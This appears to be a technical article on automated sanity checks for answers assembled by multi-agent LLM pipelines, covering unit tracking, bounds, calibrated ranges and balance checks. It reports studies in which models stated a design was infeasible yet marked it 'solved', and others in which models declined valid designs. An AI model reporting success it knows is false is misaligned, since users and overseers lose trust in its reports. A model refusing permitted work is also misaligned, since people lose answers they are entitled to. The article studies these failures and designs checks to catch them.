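# Automated sanity checks on the final answers of AI pipelines

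## Why an assembled answer needs a check of its own

A sanity check is a quick test of whether a result can be true. Someone who multiplies two even numbers and gets an odd one knows the answer is wrong without redoing the multiplication. Engineers, accountants and physicists make checks like this by habit, usually on the finished figure and often in their heads. When AI systems produce thousands of figures, no expert looks at each one, so software has to do the checking.

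Many of these figures come from pipelines, which are systems that split a question into parts, have language models answer the parts and assemble one answer. Current coding agents work this way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three of them (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. In each, a main agent decides during the run how to divide the job, starts sub-agents for the pieces and merges their results. On the hard tasks of one benchmark, Claude Code started about 134 sub-agents per task on average.

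A step check examines only the output of one part of the pipeline, while a whole-answer check examines the assembled answer and need not follow the steps that produced it. The main argument for whole-answer checks is that they can catch faults that no single part contains.

### A worked example

A country of 10 million people has 1 million electric cars. Each car travels 12,000 km a year and uses 18 kWh per 100 km. How much electricity do the cars use in a year?

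1,000,000 cars × 12,000 km × 0.18 kWh per km = 2.16 billion kWh, or 2.16 TWh.

A pipeline might look up the distance and the consumption in two model calls, pass both figures to five more calls (one for each region of the country) and add up the results. The regions contribute 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.26 TWh, for a total of 2.16 TWh. We can now plant three faults in this example, one at a time.

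| Answer | What goes wrong | Total | Ratio to the correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 2.16 TWh | 1 |
| Fault A | The regional calls read 18 kWh per 100 km as 18 kWh per km | 216 TWh | 100 |
| Fault B | The assembling step counts the smallest region twice | 2.42 TWh | 1.12 |
| Fault C | The pipeline assumes 15,000 km a year for every car | 2.70 TWh | 1.25 |

Fault A, the misread unit, is off by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude. Fault B is off by about 0.05 orders of magnitude and fault C by about 0.10. A check on size that easily catches fault A may be unable to catch the other two.

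Step checks do badly on all three faults. Under fault A, the lookup call returned a correct figure with a correct unit, and each regional call multiplied correctly. Under fault B, all five regional figures are right, and redoing the addition gives 2.42 again because the list has six entries. Under fault C, the distance is plausible and everything after it follows. A check that only confirms that each part did its own job correctly would pass every part, though one that also tested for plausible magnitudes would flag a regional call that returned 60 TWh.

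### How errors survive a chain of steps

The usual argument for worrying about pipelines is that small error rates compound. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain is correct with probability pⁿ. A chain of 20 steps that are each 99% reliable is fully correct only 82% of the time, and a chain of 69 such steps less than half the time. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a workflow system with clinical uses, reports a measured success rate of 97.08% for calls across system boundaries. From this it calculates a success rate of about 86% for a workflow with five such calls and 74% for one with ten.

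Real chains do not follow this formula closely. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models on chains of dependent requests to simulated online services. The models passed 92.9% of single subtasks. If errors were independent, the expected pass rate on chains of twenty would be 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%, excluding chains that no model could pass. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not test every intermediate step again. The rest probably arises because a model that copes with the early part of a chain tends to cope with the later part too.

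The formula's estimate can also be too optimistic. In the long runs that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examines, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. The 82% is best treated as a baseline, because the true figure depends on how errors cluster.

In Wan and colleagues' twenty-step chains, 169 of the 219 failing runs had done all the work that the grader checked along the way and failed only on the final answer, which had a wrong value, lacked a field, or was not given in the required form. Checks on the individual steps would have passed these runs. Two of the simulated environments account for 167 of the 169, so the proportion may not carry over to other tasks.

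One response is to improve the steps until errors hardly ever occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) achieves the result in its title by cutting a task into the smallest possible pieces. The method works only if each step is so small that a model is likely to give the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. When a task can be divided this way, the problem of compounding errors largely goes away. Fault B would remain, because every regional figure in it is already correct.

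### Faults between the parts

Mismatched units are the best-known case, and the most expensive example predates language models. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter. Two pieces of software each did consistent arithmetic in their own unit, but the ground software wrote the effect of thruster firings to a file in pound-seconds, and the navigation software that read the file expected newton-seconds, which differ by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), small errors built up in the trajectory estimate over nine months, and the spacecraft arrived about 170 km lower than planned.

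Language models make the same mistake. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a Mistral model gave 301 wrong answers on problems with converted units, and 265 of them were off by an exact power of ten. Of those, 70 were off by a factor of exactly 100, the same as fault A. Downstream calls seldom check such a number. *AgentAsk* (2025) compares the error to a spreadsheet formula error that contaminates every chart built on it, and recommends asking a short question about the value at the handoff. This is a step check, and it is sensible for an error that one part makes alone.

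Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes a subtler unit error, in which three agents convert the length of a steel beam in turn. The first converts metres to millimetres. The second converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and the third converts inches back to metres. Each conversion looks plausible by itself, but together they turn a length of 1 m into 1.016 m.

Double counting is one of a wider group of faults that affect quantities no single part of the pipeline is responsible for. Heng describes three agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for every run it made, but the team exceeded the limit in all five trials. When the agents were shown the running total, the team still exceeded the limit in four out of five trials. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st run, no trial exceeded the limit. Five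 trials is a small sample, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it, because an agent that tracks only its own runs cannot keep the team's total within a limit. The regional calls in the electricity example have the same problem, since none of them has the national total.

Comparing the parts with one another sometimes helps. Heng applies a theorem from database theory under which pairwise comparisons guarantee overall consistency only when the overlaps between parts form a tree, with no loops. Suppose one check requires A to equal B, another requires B to equal C, and a third requires A to differ from C. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but not all three. A pipeline in which every part reports to one coordinator has no loops, so comparisons at each handoff are enough to keep the shared figures consistent. They would not catch fault B, in which the coordinator has the right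 figure for every region but adds one of them twice.

A step check has even less to examine when a part is missing. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code divided the rebuilding of a software package among five sub-agents but assigned the core module to none of them. The result passed none of the official tests. Agents can also leave out a part that already exists. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 300 runs in which a relevant result was available but the agents ignored it or did not pass it on.

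Conflicting conventions are harder to see, since every number involved may be correct. One region could measure electricity at the wall socket and another at the battery, which leaves out charging losses. One could report a calendar year and another a financial year. *NumTrace* (2026), which tests AI agents that answer questions from company filings, gives some idea of how often a correct number is given the wrong meaning. Every agent passed the check on the value itself for at least 91.6% of scored claims. On 13F filings, in which US investment managers list their holdings, only 65.4% to 82.7% of claims also tied the number to the right concept or item. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists a related failure, in which two parties file records that disagree where the rules require them to match.

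How common these problems are depends on the system. Li and colleagues identified 804 coordination failures in 1,062 parallel runs. Only 16 involved work with no owner, and only 5 involved a missing agreement about how parts should fit together. In 213 cases, sub-agents wrote over each other's work or into the same workspace. These were coding agents, though, and a missing part is often easier to notice in a program, because the program fails to run, whereas a wrong total produces no such signal.

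### What is visible only at the end

Evidence against a wrong answer often exists before the answer goes out. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of the runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. A Claude model read and classified the runs, so these percentages include its errors. The overall pattern still seems believable, partly because people also fail to act on contradictory evidence. The Mars navigators had three ways of computing the orbit, one of which consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the others did. According to NASA, nobody resolved the discrepancy.

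Using a simple text search with no model judgment, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter at the model provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so a check of the agents' steps could not examine it.

Whole-answer checks can also work without a record of the steps, which is useful because such records are often missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

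A whole-answer check does little to locate the fault. A total of 216 TWh is plainly wrong, but the error could be in the consumption figure, the distance, the number of cars or the addition. Step checks are better at locating faults, so a pipeline needs both.

### How experts check a result

Programmers need "see whether the answer makes sense" broken down into specific checks before they can carry it out. The most usable breakdown comes from physics teaching. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) lists nine checks for students who direct AI agents to write simulations. Most of the checks take minutes. The right-hand column below applies them to the electricity example.

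| Check | What the student does | On the electric-car total |
|---|---|---|
| Units and dimensions | Confirm that the units work out | Cars × km per car × kWh per km must give kWh |
| Order of magnitude and bounds | Estimate the size roughly | Compare the total with the country's whole electricity use |
| Known answer | Run the method on a case with an exact solution | One car driving 100 km must use 18 kWh |
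| Self-consistency | Substitute the result back | Divide the total by cars and distance to recover the consumption |
| Convergence | Refine the calculation and see whether the result settles | Split the regions into districts; the total should not move |
| Conservation | Confirm that fixed quantities stay fixed | The cars in the five regions must add up to 1 million |
| Independence | Solve the problem by a different method | Estimate the total from sales of electricity at chargers |
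| Limiting cases | Try an extreme or simplified input | No cars, no electricity |
| Comparison with data | Set the result beside measurements | Compare with metered charging, where it exists |

Engelhardt ranks using a different method as the best way to get independence and asking the same model again as the worst, because its repeated answers tend to share errors. Students also have to write down what they expect before they run anything. This order matters for automated checks too, because a bound that someone sets after seeing the answer tends to fit it.

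The most important rule is that the system under test must never be the sole authority on whether it passed. AI agents often check their own work, and each check is then only as trustworthy as the agent. This is a reason to prefer rule-based checks in a pipeline, because ordinary code can run them without any model judgment. Where only a model can judge the answer, the verdict must also depend on a source other than the model that wrote it.

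The list is a teacher's proposal, and Engelhardt has no measurements of how many errors it catches. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, naming checks of dimensions, order of magnitude, limiting cases and symmetry as part of what an experimenter brings to a team. They have built several of these checks into PhysKit, a set of written procedures and scripts for AI agents. An agent using PhysKit plans its checks and sets an expected range for the answer before it starts work, and a separate agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning verifies the work. Reed, Daly and colleagues also leave a quantitative assessment for later.

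### Measuring a check

Two numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers it flags. Both are needed, because a check that flags every answer has a detection rate of 100%.

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a check catches 60% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones.

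| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All answers | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 answers that pass, 40 are wrong (4.5%), so the check has cut the error rate by more than half. However, 45 of the 105 flagged answers were correct, so reviewers spend nearly half their time on answers that need no fixing. The share of false alarms rises as the pipeline improves, because there are more correct answers to flag by mistake.

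A detection rate of 60% may be optimistic. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% for a commercial system that edits spreadsheets. The system recalculates every formula in a separate program and has a small model compare the results with the instructions. The figure comes from a company's evaluation of its own product, so the company had no obvious reason to understate it. At a rate of 20%, 80 of the 100 wrong answers would have passed.

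A passed sanity check therefore rules out some errors but does not prove that the answer is correct. The 4.5% is also an average over all kinds of answers, and a pipeline that retries until the check passes can raise it, because hard questions get more chances to produce a wrong answer that passes. The 40 missed errors are the ones that the particular check cannot detect, not a random sample of the 100. If the check rejects any total above 100 TWh and confirms that each region appears exactly once, it will always catch faults A and B but never fault C, because fault C's total of 2.70 TWh is far below the limit and covers all five regions. To reject that total, a check needs information from outside the pipeline about how far people drive.

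## Setting bounds: units, magnitudes and physical limits

Fault A makes the total a hundred times too large, and software can catch it by comparing the total with an upper limit. The comparison only makes sense if both figures measure the same kind of thing in the same unit, so the software must first keep track of units.

### Carrying units through the calculation

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time or energy, and a unit is a scale for measuring it, such as metres or hours. Software can store a dimension as a list of exponents, one for each base dimension. Speed, for example, has exponent 1 for length and −1 for time. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents and dividing them subtracts them, as *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) explains. Adding or comparing two quantities makes sense only if their exponents match.

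The Python code below does this for the electric cars with Pint, a free library of units.

```python
import pint
u = pint.UnitRegistry()
u.define("car = [car]")
u.define("person = [person]")

cars = 1_000_000 * u.car
distance = 12_000 * u.km / u.car
consumption = 18 * u.kWh / (100 * u.km)
total = (cars * distance * consumption).to("TWh")     # 2.16 TWh

people = 10_000_000 * u.person
national = (people * 6_000 * u.kWh / u.person).to("TWh")     # 60 TWh
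passes = total < national
```

The units library converts 18 kWh per 100 km into 0.18 kWh per km without using a model. Adding kilometres to kilowatt-hours stops the program with an error. If the pipeline kept the unit attached to the figure and left the multiplication to code, no regional call would contain an 18 without its unit for the model to misread.

Some programming languages catch unit errors before a program runs. In an example from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), the compiler accepts a program that subtracts mass times acceleration from a force, because both are forces. If the programmer writes velocity in place of acceleration, the compiler rejects the expression.

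Unit checking still misses fault A if a model enters the consumption in the code as 18 kWh per km. This is correctly an energy per distance, so the result, 216 TWh, has a valid unit of energy. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) points out that matching units are necessary for a correct equation but not sufficient, because a pure number such as 4π has no unit and the check cannot detect whether it is missing. The factor of 100 lost in fault A is also a pure number.

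Different quantities can also have the same dimension. The gray and the sievert, two units of radiation dose, both equal one joule per kilogram, but the sievert weights the dose by the harm it does to the body. The grader in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics problems, therefore treats them as different quantities. A pipeline needs to label quantities wherever the unit alone doesn't identify them, for example to separate electricity measured at the socket from electricity measured at the battery.

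Models should return the number and the unit in separate fields, because rules are bad at extracting them from prose. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) tested several systems on 1,500 summaries of scientific sentences, many with planted errors. A program that combined the unit library Pint with a tool for finding quantities in text had F1 scores of 0.55 on wrong units and 0.71 on errors of a factor of ten or more, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.00 and 0.97. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms.) Code is better at conversion. A smaller model that Zhang had trained for the task recognised only 36.5% of correct restatements such as 95 °C as 368.15 K, which a unit library handles easily. Code should therefore convert the units after a model has extracted the quantities from the text.

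The best time to check units is before the main calculation. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes an agent that looks for scaling laws in physical data. A language model picks out the relevant quantities from a description in ordinary English, and the system checks their dimensions against a library of 247 documented quantities. Symbolic algebra then finds the ways the quantities can combine into a pure number. For example, six quantities that describe the flow in one kind of power generator involve four independent dimensions, which leaves 6 − 4 = 2 independent combinations. The agent then searches the data for the combination that matters, so a wrong dimension at the start would corrupt the whole search.

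### Hard bounds and expected ranges

A hard bound is a limit that no correct answer can pass. The easiest ones to find are larger quantities that include the answer. For example, electric cars cannot use more electricity than the whole country does. At 6,000 kWh per person, 10 million people use 60 TWh. Fault A's total of 216 TWh is 3.6 times that, so it fails the check.

Faults B and C pass easily, at 2.42 and 2.70 TWh, and any other answer up to 28 times the correct one would pass too. A smaller category that still includes the answer gives a tighter bound, so the electricity use of all road transport would be a better comparison than the whole country's, if someone publishes it. A total also has a lower bound, because it cannot be smaller than its largest part. Here that bound is 0.60 TWh, the figure for the largest region.

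Even a hard bound depends on definitions. If the national figure covers only electricity sold through the grid, it excludes some of the electricity used by cars that charge from rooftop solar panels. That hardly matters when the answer is a small fraction of the limit, but a bound close to the expected answer needs a margin for such differences.

An expected range, or soft bound, is narrower than a hard bound and can be wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks the average car travels 9,000 to 16,000 km a year and uses 15 to 22 kWh per 100 km. For a million cars, multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of 1.35 to 3.52 TWh a year. An answer outside this range is suspicious but possible, so the software should send it for review. It can reject an answer that breaks a hard bound. Faults B and C pass this check too.

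The distance between an answer and the expected value should be the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. On this scale, half the expected value and double the expected value are equally far away, at 0.3 orders of magnitude. Subtraction understates the error in answers that are too small. If the expected value is 2.16 TWh, an answer of 0.02 TWh is about a hundred times too small but is off by only 2.14 TWh, while an answer of 4.4 TWh is about twice the expected value and is off by 2.24 TWh.

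Physicists call one order of magnitude a dex. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, use it to grade a system that reads experimental limits off published graphs, counting a point as correct if it lies within 0.3 dex of the reference. Papers express the same limit in any of a dozen incompatible ways, and a wrong conversion silently moves a curve by several orders of magnitude. The system draws the new curve in red over all the existing limits in grey, so that a human reviewer can easily spot a misplaced curve without reading any code.

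Crude bounds are useful because very large errors are common. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) classifies model errors on 580 college-level science problems, and in 35.7% of them the answer was off by more than a factor of 100.

### How wide the range should be

A tighter range catches more wrong answers but also flags more correct ones. Suppose the pipeline answers many questions like the one about electric cars, and the correct answers scatter normally around the expected values with a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.26). The rates are then as follows.

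| Largest deviation allowed | Correct answers flagged | Fault A caught | Fault B caught | Fault C caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.26 | 32% | 100% | 37% | 51% |
| Factor of 1.58 | 5% | 100% | 7% | 15% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Factor of 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No range width catches fault B reliably, because an error of 12% is smaller than the normal scatter. A range tight enough to catch half of the answers with fault C would also flag a third of the correct answers. The width hardly matters for fault A, and even a range as wide as a factor of 10 catches it without flagging correct answers.

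Improving the estimate helps far more than changing the width of the range. If the scatter were 0.03 orders of magnitude (about 7%), a range of two standard deviations would again flag 5% of correct answers, but would catch 89% of the answers with fault C and 36% of those with fault B.

### Reference data and physical formulas

Reference data, such as the national consumption figure, come from outside the pipeline, so they do not share its errors. But a published figure may cover a different year or use a different definition, and someone has to find one for each kind of question.

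A bound calculated from a physical limit requires fewer facts about the particular case. An 11 kW home charger running for all 8,760 hours of the year delivers about 96,000 kWh, so a million cars with one such charger each cannot use more than about 96 TWh a year. Fault A would require every car to draw about 25 kW day and night. This bound is looser than the 60 TWh bound from national statistics, but it can be calculated without them. It assumes that the cars charge only from these home chargers, and cars that use fast chargers could in principle exceed it.

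Recent systems test for physically impossible results but penalize them with varying severity. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) grade models on 696 engineering problems. Their grader multiplies the score for a whole solution by 0.9 if the result is physically impossible, such as one with a negative absolute temperature, an invalid unit or a broken conservation law. Separate rules cap the score of the stage where the impossible result appears. A pipeline should not release an answer that fails such a test, even though a 10% deduction may be reasonable for a student who did most of the work correctly.

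*WorldSolver* (2026) uses fixed numerical calculators to test simulations written by models, such as by checking whether solid objects pass through one another. One simulation, of a chain of colliding billiard balls, scored 99.5 for appearance and 73.7 for physics.

### Ranges that a model guesses

When neither data nor a formula exists, a pipeline can prompt a language model for a plausible range. This takes little effort and can be done for almost any question, but the ranges that models give are much too narrow.

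Coverage is the share of questions for which the stated range contains the true answer. The check flags a correct answer exactly when the range excludes it, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the coverage. A model whose 99% ranges really had 99% coverage would flag one correct answer in a hundred.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' estimated ranges contain the correct answer. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 1,000 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students, split equally between calibration and testing. One question asks how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 10¹³. The answers are powers of ten, so a model only has to get the order of magnitude right. On average, the models' 99% confidence ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. A check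 that used those ranges as bounds would therefore raise false alarms on about 35% of correct answers.

Epstein and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini for 99% ranges instead of 90% ranges raised the share that contained the true answer only from 63% to 64%. They suggest that a model produces ranges as if it were working from only some of the possible answers, with the extremes left out.

The correction they recommend is conformal prediction, which widens the ranges according to past misses. The steps are simple:

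1. Collect ranges from the model for questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the true answer lies outside the range. The number is negative if the answer lies inside.
3. Sort these distances. For 99% coverage with 500 questions, take the 496th smallest.
4. Extend every new range by that distance at both ends.

This calibration brought coverage to 99% and gave a 54% improvement in a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, so a pipeline needs a set of its own past questions with verified answers. The wider ranges also catch fewer faults. Another method needs no calibration questions and builds the range from the probabilities that the model assigns to each power of ten. It raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage at the 99% level from 64% to 90%.

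Epstein and colleagues tested small models from 2024 and 2025, but newer and larger ones have the same problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for statistics about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, even though the best models' single estimates were typically within a quarter of it. Used as a sanity check, even the best of these ranges would flag more than half of all correct answers. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently help. A version of conformal prediction that widens each range in proportion to its original width did help, and it suits questions whose answers differ greatly in size.

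Forecasting questions gave better results. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), models could search news articles before answering, and the best of eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1% coverage with 90% ranges. Coverage fell as the quantities grew, with most models above 80% for answers between 1 and 10 and most below 65% for answers above 100,000. Stating the desired confidence level in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75%, so prompts should include it.

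*CausalDS* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, though on estimating causal effects from data rather than guessing. The model's 95% ranges contained the true value 46% of the time. Across all the models tested, 72% of the ranges that missed were centred in about the right place but were too narrow, an error that widening can fix.

A model's guess is therefore the weakest of the three sources. It is good enough to set a wide range that catches errors like fault A, but setting a narrow range requires the calibration questions.

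### When a model computes the limit but accepts the violation

A pipeline could also leave the comparison to the model that does the calculation and rely on it to reject impossible requests. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested whether models do this. They posed problems about steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and spinning turbine disks, which burst above a certain speed. Two independent solvers computed the limit for each design, and Yang and Wang then set the stated load or speed a chosen percentage above or below it. In the main set, this percentage ranged from 0.3% to 30% for beams and from 0.3% to 6% for disks.

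Beyond the limit, some of the stresses the question asks for do not exist, and the prompt did not warn of this. Each reply had to report a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", the field that other software would act on. In separate calls, the models had to compute only the limit. Including the follow-up experiments, the study covers 12 models and 4,860 calls. The table shows nine of the models, from Anthropic (Opus and Fable), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

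| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Valid beams solved | Valid designs wrongly declined | Limits computed precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 20/20 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20/20 | 18/18 | 20/20 | 0/38 | 9/10 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20/20 | 18/18 | 20/20 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 17/18 | 20/20 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19/20 | 10/18 | 2/20 | 18/38 | 8/10 |
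| Gemini 4 Argon | 3/20 | 18/18 | 16/20 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 17/18 | 20/20 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 9/18 | 20/20 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 5/18 | 19/20 | 0/38 | 9/10 |

The top three models rejected practically all the impossible designs, including those only 0.01% beyond the limit in a finer set. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of the 20 impossible beams and accepted some that were 30% beyond collapse. Imprecise arithmetic cannot explain these misses, because the three models solved the valid beams well and their typical error on the limit was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. GPT-6-Luna's high score on beams means little, because it also declined almost half of the valid designs. Calls that ended without an answer count as misses, and they account for most of Gemini 4 Argon's low score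 on beams and for six of Gemini 3.8 Flash's misses.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 74 answers that accepted an impossible design. In 27 of them, all from the two Opus models, the status was "solved" even though the text included a statement that the load or speed exceeded the limit, or gave a limit lower than the load or speed. Another 29 matched an altered problem that did have a solution, such as one with a stronger beam at the middle support. The other 18 showed no sign of a check.

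Ambiguity in the question explains at most some of the misses. The question did not say which of two beam sections governs the strength at the middle support, and if the stronger section governs, all but six of the impossible beams become possible. But Opus 5 rejected only one of the remaining six, and Opus 4.8 rejected none. When Yang and Wang spelled out the rule and declared the data exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 beams, even though it stated in 13 of those replies that the design was infeasible.

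Yang and Wang (2026) had seen signs of this problem earlier, in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They tested 14 models on 30 pairs of problems, each with a valid and an impossible version. Three recent models missed 12 impossible problems between them. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. In five of these, the correction appeared only in the prose, so software that reads only the structured fields would not find it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and abstention on questions that lack necessary information.

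Changing the prompt gave mixed results. Rewording the rule for when to decline raised Opus 5's rejections on the original beams from 3 of 20 to 10. Using a separate status for each requested quantity raised them to 14, but this advantage did not carry over consistently to new designs. A prompt that penalised wrong answers heavily raised Opus 4.8's rejections of impossible disks from 5 of 18 to all 18, but it also led Haiku 5.5 to decline 16 of 20 valid beams.

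Models were much better at judging whether a design was possible when that was the only question. Yang and Wang made 80 new designs, half of them impossible, and asked just whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which saw only the beams, rejected all 20. Neither rejected a valid design. When asked for full answers to the same problems, Opus 5 had accepted 20 or 21 of the 40 impossible designs, depending on the format, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted 5 or 6 of its 20. GPT-6-Luna rejected 14 of 20 impossible disks and no valid ones, whereas it had declined at least half of the valid disks when asked for full answers.

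The practical rule is to take the verdict away from the call that produces the answer. A pipeline can ask the feasibility question in a separate call, or it can compare the stated value with the limit in code. Code is the better choice when the limit is a single number. For the disk, the burst speed ω follows from one formula:

ω² = Y(1 − a/b) / [ρ(b² − a³/b)/3 + σ/ω₀²]

Here Y is the stress at which the metal yields, a and b are the inner and outer radii, ρ is the density, and σ is the pull of the blades on the rim at the operating speed ω₀. A program that evaluates this formula and compares the operating speed with the burst speed cannot report "solved" for a disk that exceeds the limit.

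However, the comparison between the stated value and the physical limit has to determine whether a design is accepted or rejected. Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference to its rejections. In 22 of the 28 impossible designs that it accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated value. When the prompt included the correct limit and said whether the design was above or below it, the models rejected 159 of 160 impossible cases across both answer formats, but GPT-6-Luna still declined many valid disks.

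It is uncertain how well the feasibility question works beyond such problems. Yang and Wang tried it on three models and two kinds of design, each with one clear limit, and they advise testing it on both impossible and valid cases before relying on it. A pipeline built on one of the top three models might gain little from it.

Questions are harder to check when many limits could apply. In *PhysDox*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked six somewhat older models to judge 683 plans for biomedical measurements. One typical flaw is sampling a signal 500 times a second when it contains frequencies up to 500 Hz, which requires more than 1,000 samples a second. The best-performing set-up failed to recognise 20% of the fatal flaws as fatal, and on average the models flagged 21% of the valid plans. The models did worst on limits that the plan left implicit.

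Liu and colleagues also added a report from rule-based checks to the prompt. False alarms fell from 23% to 14%, but the average detection rate for fatal flaws also fell, from 59% to 54%. The rules covered only some of the possible flaws, and the models may have treated a report with no violations as evidence that the plan was sound. When a rule-based check finds a violation, the software should block the answer itself instead of passing the finding to a model for a decision.

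## Checking that totals balance: conservation laws and accounting identities

Fault B counts the smallest region twice, which makes the total 12% too high. A bound cannot reliably catch an error that small. But the fault also counts the region's cars twice, so the answer implies about 1.12 million electric cars in a country that has registered 1 million, and simple code can detect the difference.

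An invariant is a property that every correct answer must have. A balance is an invariant that equates what goes in with what comes out plus what stays. The residual is the difference between the two sides, and it should be zero apart from rounding and measurement error.

### From a conservation law to code

Most balances are versions of one equation, which covers a chosen place and period:

amount at the start + what enters + what is created − what leaves − what is used up = amount at the end

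For example, a country that starts the year with 820,000 electric cars, registers 230,000 new ones and scraps or exports 50,000 must end the year with 1,000,000. A programmer can turn the equation into a check by listing the terms, computing the residual and comparing its absolute value with a tolerance.

The regional balance is simpler because the regional car counts only have to add up to the national count. Suppose each regional call returns its number of cars, in thousands, and its electricity use.

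```python
# One entry per regional answer: (thousand cars, TWh)
entries = [(278, 0.60), (231, 0.50), (208, 0.45), (162, 0.35), (120, 0.26)]
registered = 1_000     # thousand cars, from the vehicle registry
tolerance = 3          # thousand cars, to allow for rounding

total = sum(twh for cars, twh in entries)                     # 2.16 TWh
residual = sum(cars for cars, twh in entries) - registered    # -1
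passes = abs(residual) <= tolerance
```

Under fault B, the last entry appears twice, so the residual is 119 and the check fails. It would also fail if a region were missing. Faults A and C pass the check because the misread unit and the wrong distance change the electricity per car but not the number of cars.

The check works only if the code counts the cars in the same list it adds up for the total. The national number must also come from outside the calculation. If the pipeline calculated the last region's figure by subtracting the other four from 1,000, the residual would be zero whatever those four figures were.

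*GenISys* (2026), which describes a system for designing ships, reports an audit of whether mass, forces and moments balanced in 59,940 records. Every residual was within its tolerance. The largest relative residual for distributed mass was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, against a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. However, the software enforces some of these balances itself, so a tiny residual in those is weak evidence that the design is right. All 29,970 designs in the audit balanced, but only 17,110 met all the design requirements.

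The audit did not count unavailable results as passes, and neither should a pipeline. Code that silently replaces a missing term with zero may report a false alarm or, worse, a false pass.

A total can also change legitimately when some of the quantity crosses the system's boundary. *amerta* (2026), a Python library that simulates the flood after a dam breaks, models a stretch of water with open ends, so the amount of water in it changes. The library subtracts the net inflow through the ends from the change in mass, and any remainder is water that the program has created or destroyed by mistake. Energy needs a weaker check because the abrupt front of the flood dissipates some of it. The library checks that the loss has the right sign and reports its size.

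### Tolerances for rounded figures

The correct answer in the electricity example has a residual of −1 because the pipeline rounded the regional counts to the nearest thousand. Each count can be off by up to 0.5, so the sum of the five can be off by up to 2.5. Rounding the national number to the nearest thousand adds up to another 0.5, which gives the tolerance of 3.

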